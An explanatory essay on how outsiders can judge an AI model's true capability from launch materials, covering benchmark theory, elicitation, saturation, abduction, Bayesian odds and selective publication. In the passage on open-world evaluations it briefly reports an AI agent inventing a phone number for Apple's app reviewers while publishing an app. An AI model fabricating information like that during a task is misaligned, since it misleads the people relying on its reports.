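# Inferring the true strength of an AI model from limited public evidence

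## Why a model's strength has to be inferred

An AI model's capability is what it can do when someone sets it up well and gives it enough resources. People can directly observe only particular performances, such as a model answering 94% of the questions on a test, repairing a piece of software, or writing a proof that mathematicians accept. They have to infer the model's capability from these, including what it would do on tasks nobody has tried. Outsiders usually have to do this with thin evidence. They first learn about a new model from what its developer publishes at launch: a post with a table of scores, a longer technical document called a system card, and perhaps a few showcase results. Independent testers and ordinary users add to this later, if they get access.

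Four models from 2026, all since followed by stronger ones, illustrate the problem. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to partner organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes this largely to its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. That same month, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of the company's new flagship. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

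### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real programming problems that engineers have checked for solvability, and Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of them, averaged over five runs. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that such a score is an inference, rather than a measurement like a weight, and that it presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means. Evaluators rarely state such a theory for a general-purpose model, though one is easy to state for a program that detects a single rare disease: a good program reports the disease when it is present and raises no alarm when it is absent.

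They rely on one all the same, and it is nearly always the simplest. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and human exams, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

Classical test theory treats a score as true ability θ plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to θ. Capability is then the average share of correct answers, with every question counting equally. Item response theory instead gives each question its own difficulty b and sensitivity a to a hidden ability θ. The probability of a right answer is σ(aθ − b), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills that the test-taker has or lacks. They also allow for slips by test-takers who have all the skills a question needs and lucky guesses by those who don't.

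The choice of theory can change a model's estimated ability. Jo and Wilson gave seven open-source models eight tasks and analysed the same kind of answers under several theories. One model was equally accurate on two of the tasks but had a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. The models ranked in mostly the same order under classical test theory and item response theory, though item response theory sometimes separated models that average accuracy could not. So the choice of theory seems to affect the ranking less than the size of the gaps between models, which is unfortunately what people most want to know about a new model.

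A deeper trouble is that all these theories come from the study of people, and assume that errors are noise. AI models err more systematically than that. Their answers shift with the phrasing of a question, with settings such as the amount of randomness in their choice of words, and with whatever else is in the conversation. Jo and Wilson therefore expand the equation:

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

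Here s, r and g are the shifts due to the phrasing x, the settings h and the context c. A benchmark normally contains one phrasing of each question, and the same few people or the same procedure produced all the phrasings. There is therefore no reason to expect the phrasing effect to average out, and nobody can separate it from θ. Adding more questions in the same style would not help. Rewording each question several times helps somewhat, though no set of rewordings matches the full range of ways people might ask it.

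Jo and Wilson accept that benchmarks can be used to give developers a quick number to steer their work and to predict results in actual use. Average accuracy may be enough for the first purpose if it tracks what developers care about, and the second may not depend on what the score means. But they argue that the assumptions behind a score start to matter when people take it out of its original setting and use it to make claims about progress in general. An outsider who judges a model from a launch table is doing this. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score should mean, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the result holds under a different theory.

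### Elicitation

Testers partly control the settings and context in that equation. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, settings and computing budget to bring out what a model can do, and it can affect results as much as switching to a new model.

A model's score depends partly on how it is tested. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of practical command-line tasks, under the official time limits. It scored 92.1% after Anthropic applied some pending corrections to the tasks and extended the limits to four hours. The same changes raised the score of OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 from 68.3% to 75.3%. On a task of speeding up low-level code, Mythos Preview reached a 399-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of its work). Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 190-fold with the same scaffold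 and 427-fold with an experimental one. An observer who saw only the 399 and 427 figures would have ranked Opus 4.6 higher, which is the wrong order if the rest of Anthropic's results are any guide. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on that benchmark, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, depending on the software through which it played.

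*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the model was elicited is only a claim about one test configuration. It cites 2024 work by the evaluation group METR, which found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks.

### What a success and a failure establish

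A verified success shows that a model can do a task under some conditions, but a failure may be due to either a lack of ability or a poor set-up. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can therefore establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Their best example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that period, at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers built a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

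The lower bound applies only to the task the model did, and a claim about similar tasks needs a further argument. It also shows only that the model can do the task, not how reliably. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. This is good evidence that agents can publish apps, but weak evidence of how often one would manage it unattended. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a one-off success may be little guide to a typical attempt when the underlying chance of success is low.

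Failures deserve somewhat more weight than Barnett and Thiergart's argument might suggest. They are right that testers cannot know when they have got the best out of a model, and this matters a great deal to someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe. But an outsider who only wants a good estimate can still give more weight to a failure after weeks of skilled effort than to one at the first prompt. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that fail because they meet a CAPTCHA or a request limit, and such failures are almost no evidence that the model is weak.

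### When a benchmark runs out

Even a well-elicited score becomes uninformative near the top of the scale. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. That level may be below 100%, since some questions may be faulty. When the scores bunch together well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

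Akhtar and colleagues use an index to measure how close the top scores on a benchmark are. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute exp(−R²). The result is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and near 0 when it is large. In the launch table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the top five scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, range from 93.7% to 96.0% and come from models of three companies. The index for these scores is about 0.93, and Akhtar and colleagues call anything from 0.9 upwards very high saturation.

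That label depends on how the formula counts questions. It uses the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to keep huge benchmarks from dominating. If it used all 198 questions, the index for GPQA Diamond would drop to about 0.34, in the moderate band. But the gap is still only about one standard error, so we still cannot use these scores to rank the five models.

Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Newer benchmarks fared only somewhat better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, reports that the study found these levels of saturation in 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those under two. Developers' private tests also saturate. Anthropic had used a suite of research tasks to show that its models fell short of certain dangerous abilities, but Mythos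 Preview, like the models just before it, passed the top human threshold on all of them. The company then had to rely on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions, and it acknowledged that both involve more uncertainty.

### Rival explanations of an impressive result

Suppose that a developer reports a result that no earlier model achieved. Several things could account for it, alone or together:

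- The model is stronger.
- It had more computing per task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview's accuracy rose as Anthropic let it process more text. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives the best score at any effort setting, which may not be the setting that a customer uses.
- It had better tools, or people helped it. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, without tools and 64.7% with them.
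- Someone chose a task that suits such models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train for.
- The training data contained the test material or something close to it.
- The developer published the successes and left out the failures. This distorts evidence in ways that have their own statistics.

Weighing such hypotheses against each other is inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, and sometimes the published evidence helps considerably in choosing between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored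 5.5%.

Prior exposure may well explain part of the perfect score, though the fresh flaws may also be harder. Prior exposure does not explain Astra's lead, which is larger on the fresh material than on the old. More computing is also unlikely to explain the lead, because Astra produced far less text than Sol in the new test. A stronger model is therefore the main remaining explanation, though OpenAI built the test, ran it and decided to publish it.

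### Who holds the evidence

The developer has nearly all the information needed to rule out these explanations: the training data, versions of the model from different stages of training, the failed attempts and its staff's daily experience. For example, Anthropic could search its training data for the images in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about pictures, find a large fraction of them there and drop the benchmark from its report, whereas an outsider would have seen only a high score.

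Invited testers, including government bodies and groups such as METR, can run their own tasks before a model's release, and some get a version without the usual safeguards. Running their own tasks protects against a badly chosen test, but it does not by itself show them how many attempts the developer made before a success it reports. The developer also decides whom to invite.

The public gets access to a model last, and may get a different product. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government (quoted in Willison, 2026), and general access came the next month (Android Authority). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as one set of model weights with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a member of the public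 testing Fable 5's hacking skills will mostly be testing Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had no public version, and Anthropic noted that the model's system card made up a much larger share of the available information than usual.

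## Inference to the best explanation and its limits

An outsider without the developer's records has to reason backwards from a published result to what produced it. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning for more than a century, mostly with examples from science and daily life, and they disagree about how far to trust it.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Igor Douven distinguishes three kinds of inference. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if a model has solved a problem, then it can solve that problem under at least some conditions. An induction rests only on observed frequencies. If a model answered 94% of a random sample of questions, it will probably answer about 94% of the remaining ones. In an abduction, the conclusion also goes beyond the premises, but we draw it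 because it would explain them. In Douven's example, two friends, Tim and Harry, have fallen out badly, and someone then sees them jogging together. Most people would conclude, without any statistics about quarrels and jogging, that the two have made up, because this best explains the jog.

New information can undermine an abductive conclusion even when all the original premises remain true, which cannot happen with a valid deduction. If Tim and Harry are seen jogging together, we might infer that they are friends. The jog becomes weak evidence of friendship if we learn that they used to run a business together and still have money matters to settle. Similarly, an opinion about a model's strength can be reasonable on launch day and unreasonable a week later without anyone having made a mistake.

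An inference from numbers may still be an inference to the best explanation. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are grey because that would best explain what she has seen. Readers of benchmark tables reason similarly when they infer from a model's high score on programming problems that it is skilled at programming. They take skill to be the cause of the score, which is a stronger claim than that the model will score similarly on similar problems.

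Abduction has some famous successes. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unseen eighth planet was disturbing the orbit, rather than concluding that the theory was false. Astronomers discovered the planet, Neptune, soon afterwards.

### Finding hypotheses and choosing among them

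The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term "abduction" for reasoning that follows this pattern. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. For an AI model, C might be a result that no earlier model achieved, and A a large increase in capability. A reason to suspect A is much weaker than a reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains that Peirce saw abduction as the step that supplies hypotheses. Deduction then draws predictions from them, and induction tests the hypotheses by how many of those predictions come true.

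Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that nobody could get a new idea from this pattern, because A already appears in the second premise. He considered reading it as a way to choose which ideas are worth testing, but infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact, so it would admit far too many. Douven thinks this second objection may fail if "a matter of course" requires a satisfactory explanation, of which there may be only a handful.

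Thinking of hypotheses and choosing among them are different tasks, and a person can do one well and the other badly. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate stages and find that researchers often study just one and call it abductive reasoning.

Several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence. In his 1965 paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation", Gilbert Harman held that one must be able to reject all the others before inferring that one of them is true. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* points out that he spent only two sentences on how to do this, mentioning simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and how ad hoc it is. His main aim was to show that sound generalisation is a special case of explanatory reasoning. We may infer that all As are Bs when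 this would best explain why all the observed As are Bs.

Harman also argued that his account reveals hidden assumptions. A reader who learns a fact from a scientific journal assumes that no misprint has turned a truth into a falsehood, and the absence of a misprint is part of the best explanation of the printed sentence. Other philosophers have extended this to testimony in general. Jonathan Adler, whom Douven quotes, holds that the best explanation of someone's assertion is normally that the person believes it for responsible reasons. A company about to sell a model has a reason besides belief to praise it, which weakens the inference more for a phrase such as "generational leap" than for a score that outsiders can check later.

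### Likely and lovely explanations

The "best" explanation can mean the most likely one or the "loveliest" one, which Peter Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, defines as the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to cause sleep is almost certainly correct but gives almost no understanding. Lipton argues that a rule of inferring the most likely explanation would be nearly empty, because we want to know how people judge what is likely. He proposes that they use loveliness as a guide. Lovely explanations cover many kinds of facts, cover them precisely, describe a mechanism, unify things that seemed unrelated, and simplify the overall picture.

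"The new model is far stronger" is a lovely explanation of a launch because it accounts at once for the scores, the showcase results and the staff's enthusiasm. The competing account often combines several causes, such as more computing, a better tool and a fortunate choice of problem. Lipton admits that it is unclear why the loveliest explanation should also be the likeliest. Douven cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated simple explanations. But in an analysis of Douven's own experiments, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate. Neither result comes from product launches, where the simple explanation probably deserves extra suspicion because it comes from the company selling the model.

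Lipton's remarks on contrasts are more directly useful. People who ask for an explanation often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and a good answer must name something that made the difference. His example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who studied childbed fever, an often fatal disease, at a hospital with two maternity wards. Almost all the cases were in one ward, which ruled out causes that affected both equally, such as an epidemic in the surrounding districts. Medical students went straight from autopsies to examining women in that ward but not in the other, and Semmelweis inferred that the students carried the infection. After he had them disinfect their hands, his hypothesis also explained why women caught the fever before the change but not after it.

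A model's success can have many explanations, and a control run can rule some of them out. In a control run, testers give the same task to an earlier or rival model under the same conditions and budget. If the model's predecessor failed with the same tools and budget, these cannot explain the difference. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on recently found software flaws came close to a control run, and it was more informative than Astra's perfect score on the original test.

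### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule makes it possible to weigh explanations without deciding what "best" means. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, it can take this form:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true, which statisticians call a likelihood. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two hypotheses' likelihoods. The evidence changes the odds only to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, however striking it is.

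In an invented example with illustrative figures, a company reports that its new model has solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for years. One hypothesis is a large jump, in which the model is much more capable than its predecessor at most kinds of work. The other is a modest gain with a wide search, in which the model is slightly more capable and the company tried it on a great many problems and reported the best result. Large jumps are rarer, so an outsider starts by giving the first hypothesis a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

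The outsider thinks the company would have such a result to report with probability 0.8 after a large jump and 0.5 after a modest gain plus a wide search. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so the odds of a large jump become 1.6 to 3 and its probability rises from 25% to about 35%. The outsider then learns that an older model can do half of the work. Given the report, the outsider puts the probability of this at 0.2 if there was a large jump and 0.6 if there was not. This likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds fall to 1.6 to 9 and the probability drops to about 15%, which is lower than before the company reported anything.

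The next table changes one of the figures at a time.

| Change | Large jump, after the report | Large jump, after the news of the older model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 15% |
| The report is certain after a large jump (1 instead of 0.8) | 40% | 18% |
| Even starting odds | 62% | 35% |
| The report is very likely after a modest gain (0.8 instead of 0.5) | 25% | 10% |
| The report is very unlikely after a modest gain (0.05 instead of 0.5) | 84% | 64% |

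The conclusion depends most on the 0.5, the chance that the company would have had such a result to report even if the model had improved little. Raising the 0.8 to its maximum of 1 would bring the probability of a large jump to only 40%, so that figure matters less, even though it concerns the more interesting hypothesis. The 0.5 could change much more, and its proper value depends largely on how many problems the company tried and how it chose what to publish.

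The older model's performance is also worth checking before anyone knows which explanation the result will support. If the older model had failed to do half of the work, that result would have had a likelihood of 0.8 given a large jump and 0.4 otherwise, and the probability of a large jump would have risen from 35% to 52%.

### The best of a bad lot

These percentages assume that one of the two hypotheses is true. Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), attacked inference to the best explanation on this point. People can compare only the explanations that somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Before believing it, they need a reason to think that the truth is probably on the list, and the comparison cannot supply one. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, add that the problem would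 remain even if the best of all possible explanations were generally true, because people may not have thought of that explanation.

Even a complete list of possible explanations would not guarantee that the best one is probably true. Van Fraassen imagines a race that one of six horses will probably win, and horse No. 1 is the best of the six. He turns away and hears a great cheer at the finish. The best explanation of the cheer is that No. 1 has won, but the probability of that may still be less than half.

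Adding a third hypothesis to the invented case shows how a gap in the list can distort the probabilities. In this hypothesis, a narrow leap, the model is far better at this one kind of problem and hardly better at anything else. Suppose narrow leaps are twice as common as large jumps, so that the starting odds for a large jump, a modest gain plus a wide search, and a narrow leap are 1 to 3 to 2. Suppose also that a narrow leap makes both pieces of evidence exactly as probable as a large jump does. After the report, the three probabilities are about 21%, 38% and 41%. The narrow leap is now the most probable explanation, and an outsider who had left it out would have given a modest gain plus a wide search 65% instead of 38%. After the news of the older model, the probabilities are 12%, 65% and 23%.

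Adding the third hypothesis does not change the odds between the original two, which are still 1.6 to 3 after the report and 1.6 to 9 after the news of the older model. An incomplete list can distort the probability of each hypothesis, but not their relative odds. This fits Theo Kuipers's proposed repair to the rule, which Douven discusses. Kuipers would infer only that the best available explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. Alan Musgrave and Lipton would keep the stronger conclusion but allow it only when the explanation is also good enough, though Douven notes that nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough".

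*Is the Best Good Enough?* (Lipton 1993) explains why a comparison may not satisfy someone who has to make a decision. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is likelier to work than any other drug. Lipton therefore tries to defeat van Fraassen's objection outright. He restates it as two premises, that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of and that they have no reason to expect the truth to be among them. If both premises held, believing the top theory would be like expecting a runner to win the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain.

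One of Lipton's replies is that nobody needs a list of every possible theory. A theory and its denial cover all the possibilities, so anyone who can reliably rank those two can tell which is true. Douven answers a similar proposal by pointing out that "none of the above" makes hardly any definite predictions. The same difficulty arises with Bayes' rule. An outsider can guess how probable the company's report is if there was a large jump, but has little basis for guessing how probable it is if every listed hypothesis is false.

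Lipton's other reply is that the two premises conflict. Scientists rank new theories using theories they already accept. If the ranking is reliable, those accepted theories must be at least roughly true. But scientists arrived at them by the same process of proposing and ranking, so that process must often produce roughly true theories. Philosophers still dispute whether the original rule can survive. Dellsén (2017) argues in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that the most influential defences of the rule do not answer the objection, and that its supporters should revise the rule instead. Kevin Davey holds in *There Are No Bad Lots* that the objection refutes only badly formulated versions of the rule.

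Lipton's argument about background theories is persuasive for a mature science, but less so for judging a new AI model. An outsider's beliefs about what a given computing budget can achieve, or how much a better scaffold can raise a score, may be based on models that are a year old. An outsider who relies on those beliefs may misrank even the hypotheses they have considered.

### The charge of incoherence

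Van Fraassen also objects to applying Bayes' rule and then adding a bonus for explanatory power. In his example, Peter considers a die that may have any of ten biases, all equally likely at first. The weakest bias gives an ace on a tenth of tosses and the strongest gives one every time. After four aces in a row, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a fifth at 0.87. A preacher persuades Peter to give extra credence to the bias that best explains the run, which raises his probability for a fifth ace to 0.9.

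A friend who knows about this sells Peter three bets before the first toss, all at prices that Peter considers fair:

- $325.05 for a bet that pays $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not.
- $970.67 for a bet that pays $1,300 if the first four tosses are not all aces.
- $76.00 for a bet that pays $300 if they are.

Peter pays $1,371.72 in total for the bets. If the first four tosses are not all aces, he collects $1,300. If they are, he collects $300 and sells the first bet back for $1,000, which seems fair because he now puts the chance of a miss on the next toss at 0.1. He loses $71.72 either way and could have worked this out in advance. By Bayes' rule the bet he sold back was worth about $1,283, so the bonus made him sell it for too little. Van Fraassen concludes that any rule that adds such a bonus is incoherent, because anyone who follows it can accept a set of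 bets that is certain to lose money.

Defenders of the bonus have answered in two ways. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms pointed out that a loss in one respect may be worth a gain in another, and Douven's later work suggests a possible gain. Some versions of the rule give a high probability to the true hypothesis sooner, on average, than Bayes' rule does. Douven has also argued that coherence is a property of a whole package of rules for forming beliefs and making decisions. Peter's package, for example, also includes a rule to trade at whatever price his current probabilities make fair. Douven has described a coherent package that includes an explanatory bonus.

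Lipton avoids adding a bonus for the best explanation by suggesting that people use explanatory considerations to set their starting odds and likelihoods, then apply Bayes' rule as usual. Douven finds this advice imprecise. Mainstream Bayesians allow any consistent starting odds, so someone who already favours the best explanation for no particular reason seems to follow Lipton's advice.

Van Fraassen's warning is useful for judging a model even if Douven is right about the philosophy. Suppose someone in the invented case hears the report and moves to 50% instead of 35% because a large jump would explain so much. The 0.8 already reflects how well a large jump explains the report, so the extra 15 points count this twice. Reaching a firm opinion sooner is also of doubtful benefit when a company has selected the evidence that arrives first. Lipton's proposal seems the most practical of the three.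 For instance, a developer's disclosure of a much larger training run is a reason to raise the starting odds of a large jump before looking at any results.

Van Fraassen also argues that a more explanatory claim must be more informative, and that a more informative claim cannot be more likely to be true. Douven replies that this is obvious only when one claim adds something to the other. Launch stories often add a cause to a claim about performance. "The model made a large jump because of a new training method" explains more than "the model made a large jump", but it cannot be more probable.

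### Which explanations go missing

The rival explanations a person can list depend on what the person knows. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* illustrates this with a beachcomber who takes marks in the sand for footprints. If he has never heard of radioactive decay, he cannot have ruled it out as the cause. In the same way, a reader who does not know what a scaffold is cannot have ruled out a better scaffold. Evaluators are at least familiar with the standard alternatives to the explanation that a model is stronger, such as extra computing or exposure to the test material, but some others seem easier to overlook.

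The two hypotheses in the invented case leave out combinations, for example. A model may have made a large jump and also have had a very wide search behind its best result. If this possibility is ignored, evidence of a wide search might wrongly seem to refute the jump. Harman, in *Competition for Evidential Support*, points out that hypotheses can compete for the same evidence without contradicting each other, and that the principles for telling which ones compete are obscure.

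Outsiders may attribute a new model's success on a problem to the model alone. The older model might have solved it too with a good setup. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, more than doubled its best code speedup when Anthropic changed only the scaffold. The problem may also have been easier than its reputation suggested, if few experts had spent much time on it.

Sceptics determined not to be fooled by a launch may list only explanations on which the model is weaker than it looks. It may equally be stronger than it looks, because the testers used poor software or a small budget. If nobody had tried the other software, people could have attributed GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 to many different weaknesses in the model.

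### When "we cannot tell yet" is the right verdict

Lipton observes that scientists sometimes decline to infer any of the available hypotheses, so his rule requires the best one to be good enough. There is no general criterion for "good enough", but an outsider can at least check how much the answer depends on figures that nobody outside the company can estimate. If the 0.5 in the invented case could be anything from 0.05 to 0.8, the probability of a large jump given the report could be anywhere from 84% down to 25%, and announcing 35% would be misleading. Douven describes a modest kind of Bayesian who would not apply the method in such a case unless enough further evidence was coming to make the initial guesses irrelevant.

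Sometimes the evidence cannot separate two hypotheses even when the figures are accurate. A large general improvement in a model and a narrow one predict the same results on the problem it solved, so distinguishing them requires results from unrelated kinds of work rather than further study of that problem.

"We cannot tell yet" can also be an evasion. If every defensible set of figures puts the probability of the large jump below 20%, an outsider can call it improbable, even though each figure is a guess. That answer should also be limited to questions that are still open. A verified solution shows that the model can solve the problem, even if its general strength is still unknown.

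People often have to act before they can tell how strong a model is. Van Fraassen borrows an example from William James about a walker in the mountains who must jump a crevasse or die of exposure overnight. She jumps, but this doesn't show that she expects to get across. Similarly, a bank might speed up its security repairs after the launch of a model said to be good at hacking, even if it sees only a 15% chance that the model is much better at hacking than earlier ones, because the repairs cost much less than a successful attack. Other outsiders would be wrong to take the bank's haste as evidence that the model is strong.

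## What selective publication does to the evidence

In the hypothetical case of the solved problem, the conclusion depended mostly on how much the company had tried and how it chose what to publish. The selection rule is therefore part of the evidence, though companies seldom report it with the result.

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington describes an imaginary zoologist who studies sea life with a net whose mesh is two inches wide. Everything he catches is longer than two inches, and he concludes that the sea holds no smaller creatures. But he would have made the same catch whether or not smaller creatures exist, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he learns nothing about them, however many fish he catches with that net.

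Scientific journals can present a biased sample of the research done. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described the "file drawer" problem, in which researchers publish the studies that find an effect and leave the rest unpublished. In his worst case, none of the effects are real, and journals print only the one study in 20 that passes the usual statistical test by chance.

Annie Franco and colleagues traced a set of social-science experiments in 2014 and found that researchers had never written up about two-thirds of the null results, as Lee recounts in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). In the same study, researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and the gap in publication was 40 points (Chauhan, *Dead Science Walking*, 2026). Much of the filtering happened before any editor saw a manuscript. An AI developer has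 even more control, because it runs the tests, writes the report and publishes it.

### Successes without a denominator

Suppose a developer publishes ten problems that its model has solved, as OpenAI did with ten proofs from Astra. The success rate depends on how many attempts the ten came from, but the solutions look the same whether there were 12 attempts (a success rate of 83%), 500 (2%) or 4,000 (0.25%).

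Ten verified solutions show that the model can solve those ten problems, no matter how many failures the developer left out. Selection affects claims about what the model usually does, such as how likely it is to solve an eleventh problem that somebody else picks.

Even a published denominator needs interpretation. Five hundred attempts could mean 500 problems with one try each, or ten problems with 50 tries and one success each. The rate per try is 2% either way, but in the second case the model eventually solved every problem. At 2% per try, 35 tries give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. A 2% success rate may be good enough for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, because the failures use only computing time. It would be useless for legal advice if the client received 49 bad answers with each good one and could not tell which was which.

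A low rate also doesn't show that a model is weak. Solving 0.25% of a list of problems that have defeated experts for decades could be a remarkable achievement. Judging that requires the older model's result on the same list. The new model's ten solutions out of 4,000 are a large advance if the older model found none, but no advance if it found nine. Such comparisons are much less certain when there are few attempts. Ten successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 98%, by the usual 95% standard. An older model that failed all 12 could still have a true rate of up to 22%.

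Now suppose that the company in the invented case tried the new model on more than one problem. The model has a 3% chance of solving any one problem of this kind if it made a large jump, and a 0.1% chance if it made a modest gain. The company announces that the model solved one problem and does not mention how it did on the rest. As before, the outsider starts with odds of 1 to 3 for a large jump.

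| Problems tried | Chance of a success to report after a modest gain | Chance of a success to report after a large jump | Probability of a large jump, given the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% | 91% |
| 50 | 5% | 78% | 84% |
| 700 | 50% | almost 100% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 98% | almost 100% | 25% |

With 4,000 problems, the company will almost certainly have something to report whichever hypothesis is true, so the announcement doesn't change the outsider's initial estimate of 25%. An outsider who doesn't know the number of problems could defend almost any figure in the last column.

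The full count from the same 4,000 problems would be excellent evidence. We would expect about four solutions after a modest gain and about 120 after a large jump, so the two would be easy to tell apart. A developer with a strong model would therefore often benefit from publishing the denominator. Outsiders have some reason to be suspicious when a developer doesn't publish it, though perhaps less than one might think.

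### The best of many tries

A related problem affects scores. A developer usually has several versions of a model from different stages of training, and it can test each with different prompts, tools and settings. If it publishes the highest score, part of that score is luck.

The amount of luck is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that N variants all have the same true score θ, and that each measured score differs from θ by an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. The expected highest score is then

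E[highest score] = θ + m(N) × s

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column of the table uses a standard error of 2 points, which is about right for a model that answers 70% of a 500-question test correctly.

| Variants tested | Expected luck in the best score, in standard errors | Expected luck with a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
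| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

Three points could easily be the whole gap between two leading models on a launch table. Going from one variant to ten adds more luck than going from ten to 100. Repeated testing does no harm if the developer reports the average, because an average doesn't tend to rise with the number of runs. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview's score on SWE-bench Verified, which is an average of five runs.

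Real variants are seldom equally good, so picking the highest scorer selects for quality as well as luck. If true scores and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest scorer of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, so the winner should keep about 2.2 points of it on a fresh test of the same kind.

The simple formula also overstates the effect of luck when all the variants answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all their scores rise. Only errors that differ between variants affect which one comes first, and for closely related variants these may be considerably smaller than the published standard error.

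### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results. Leaving ties aside, a model with a score d points higher than another's wins a vote between them with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 50-point lead thus means winning about 57% of the time, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

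In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed data on about two million of these contests. They found that some developers tested many variants privately and made only their favourite public. Before the release of Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after Cohere's experience of submitting one.

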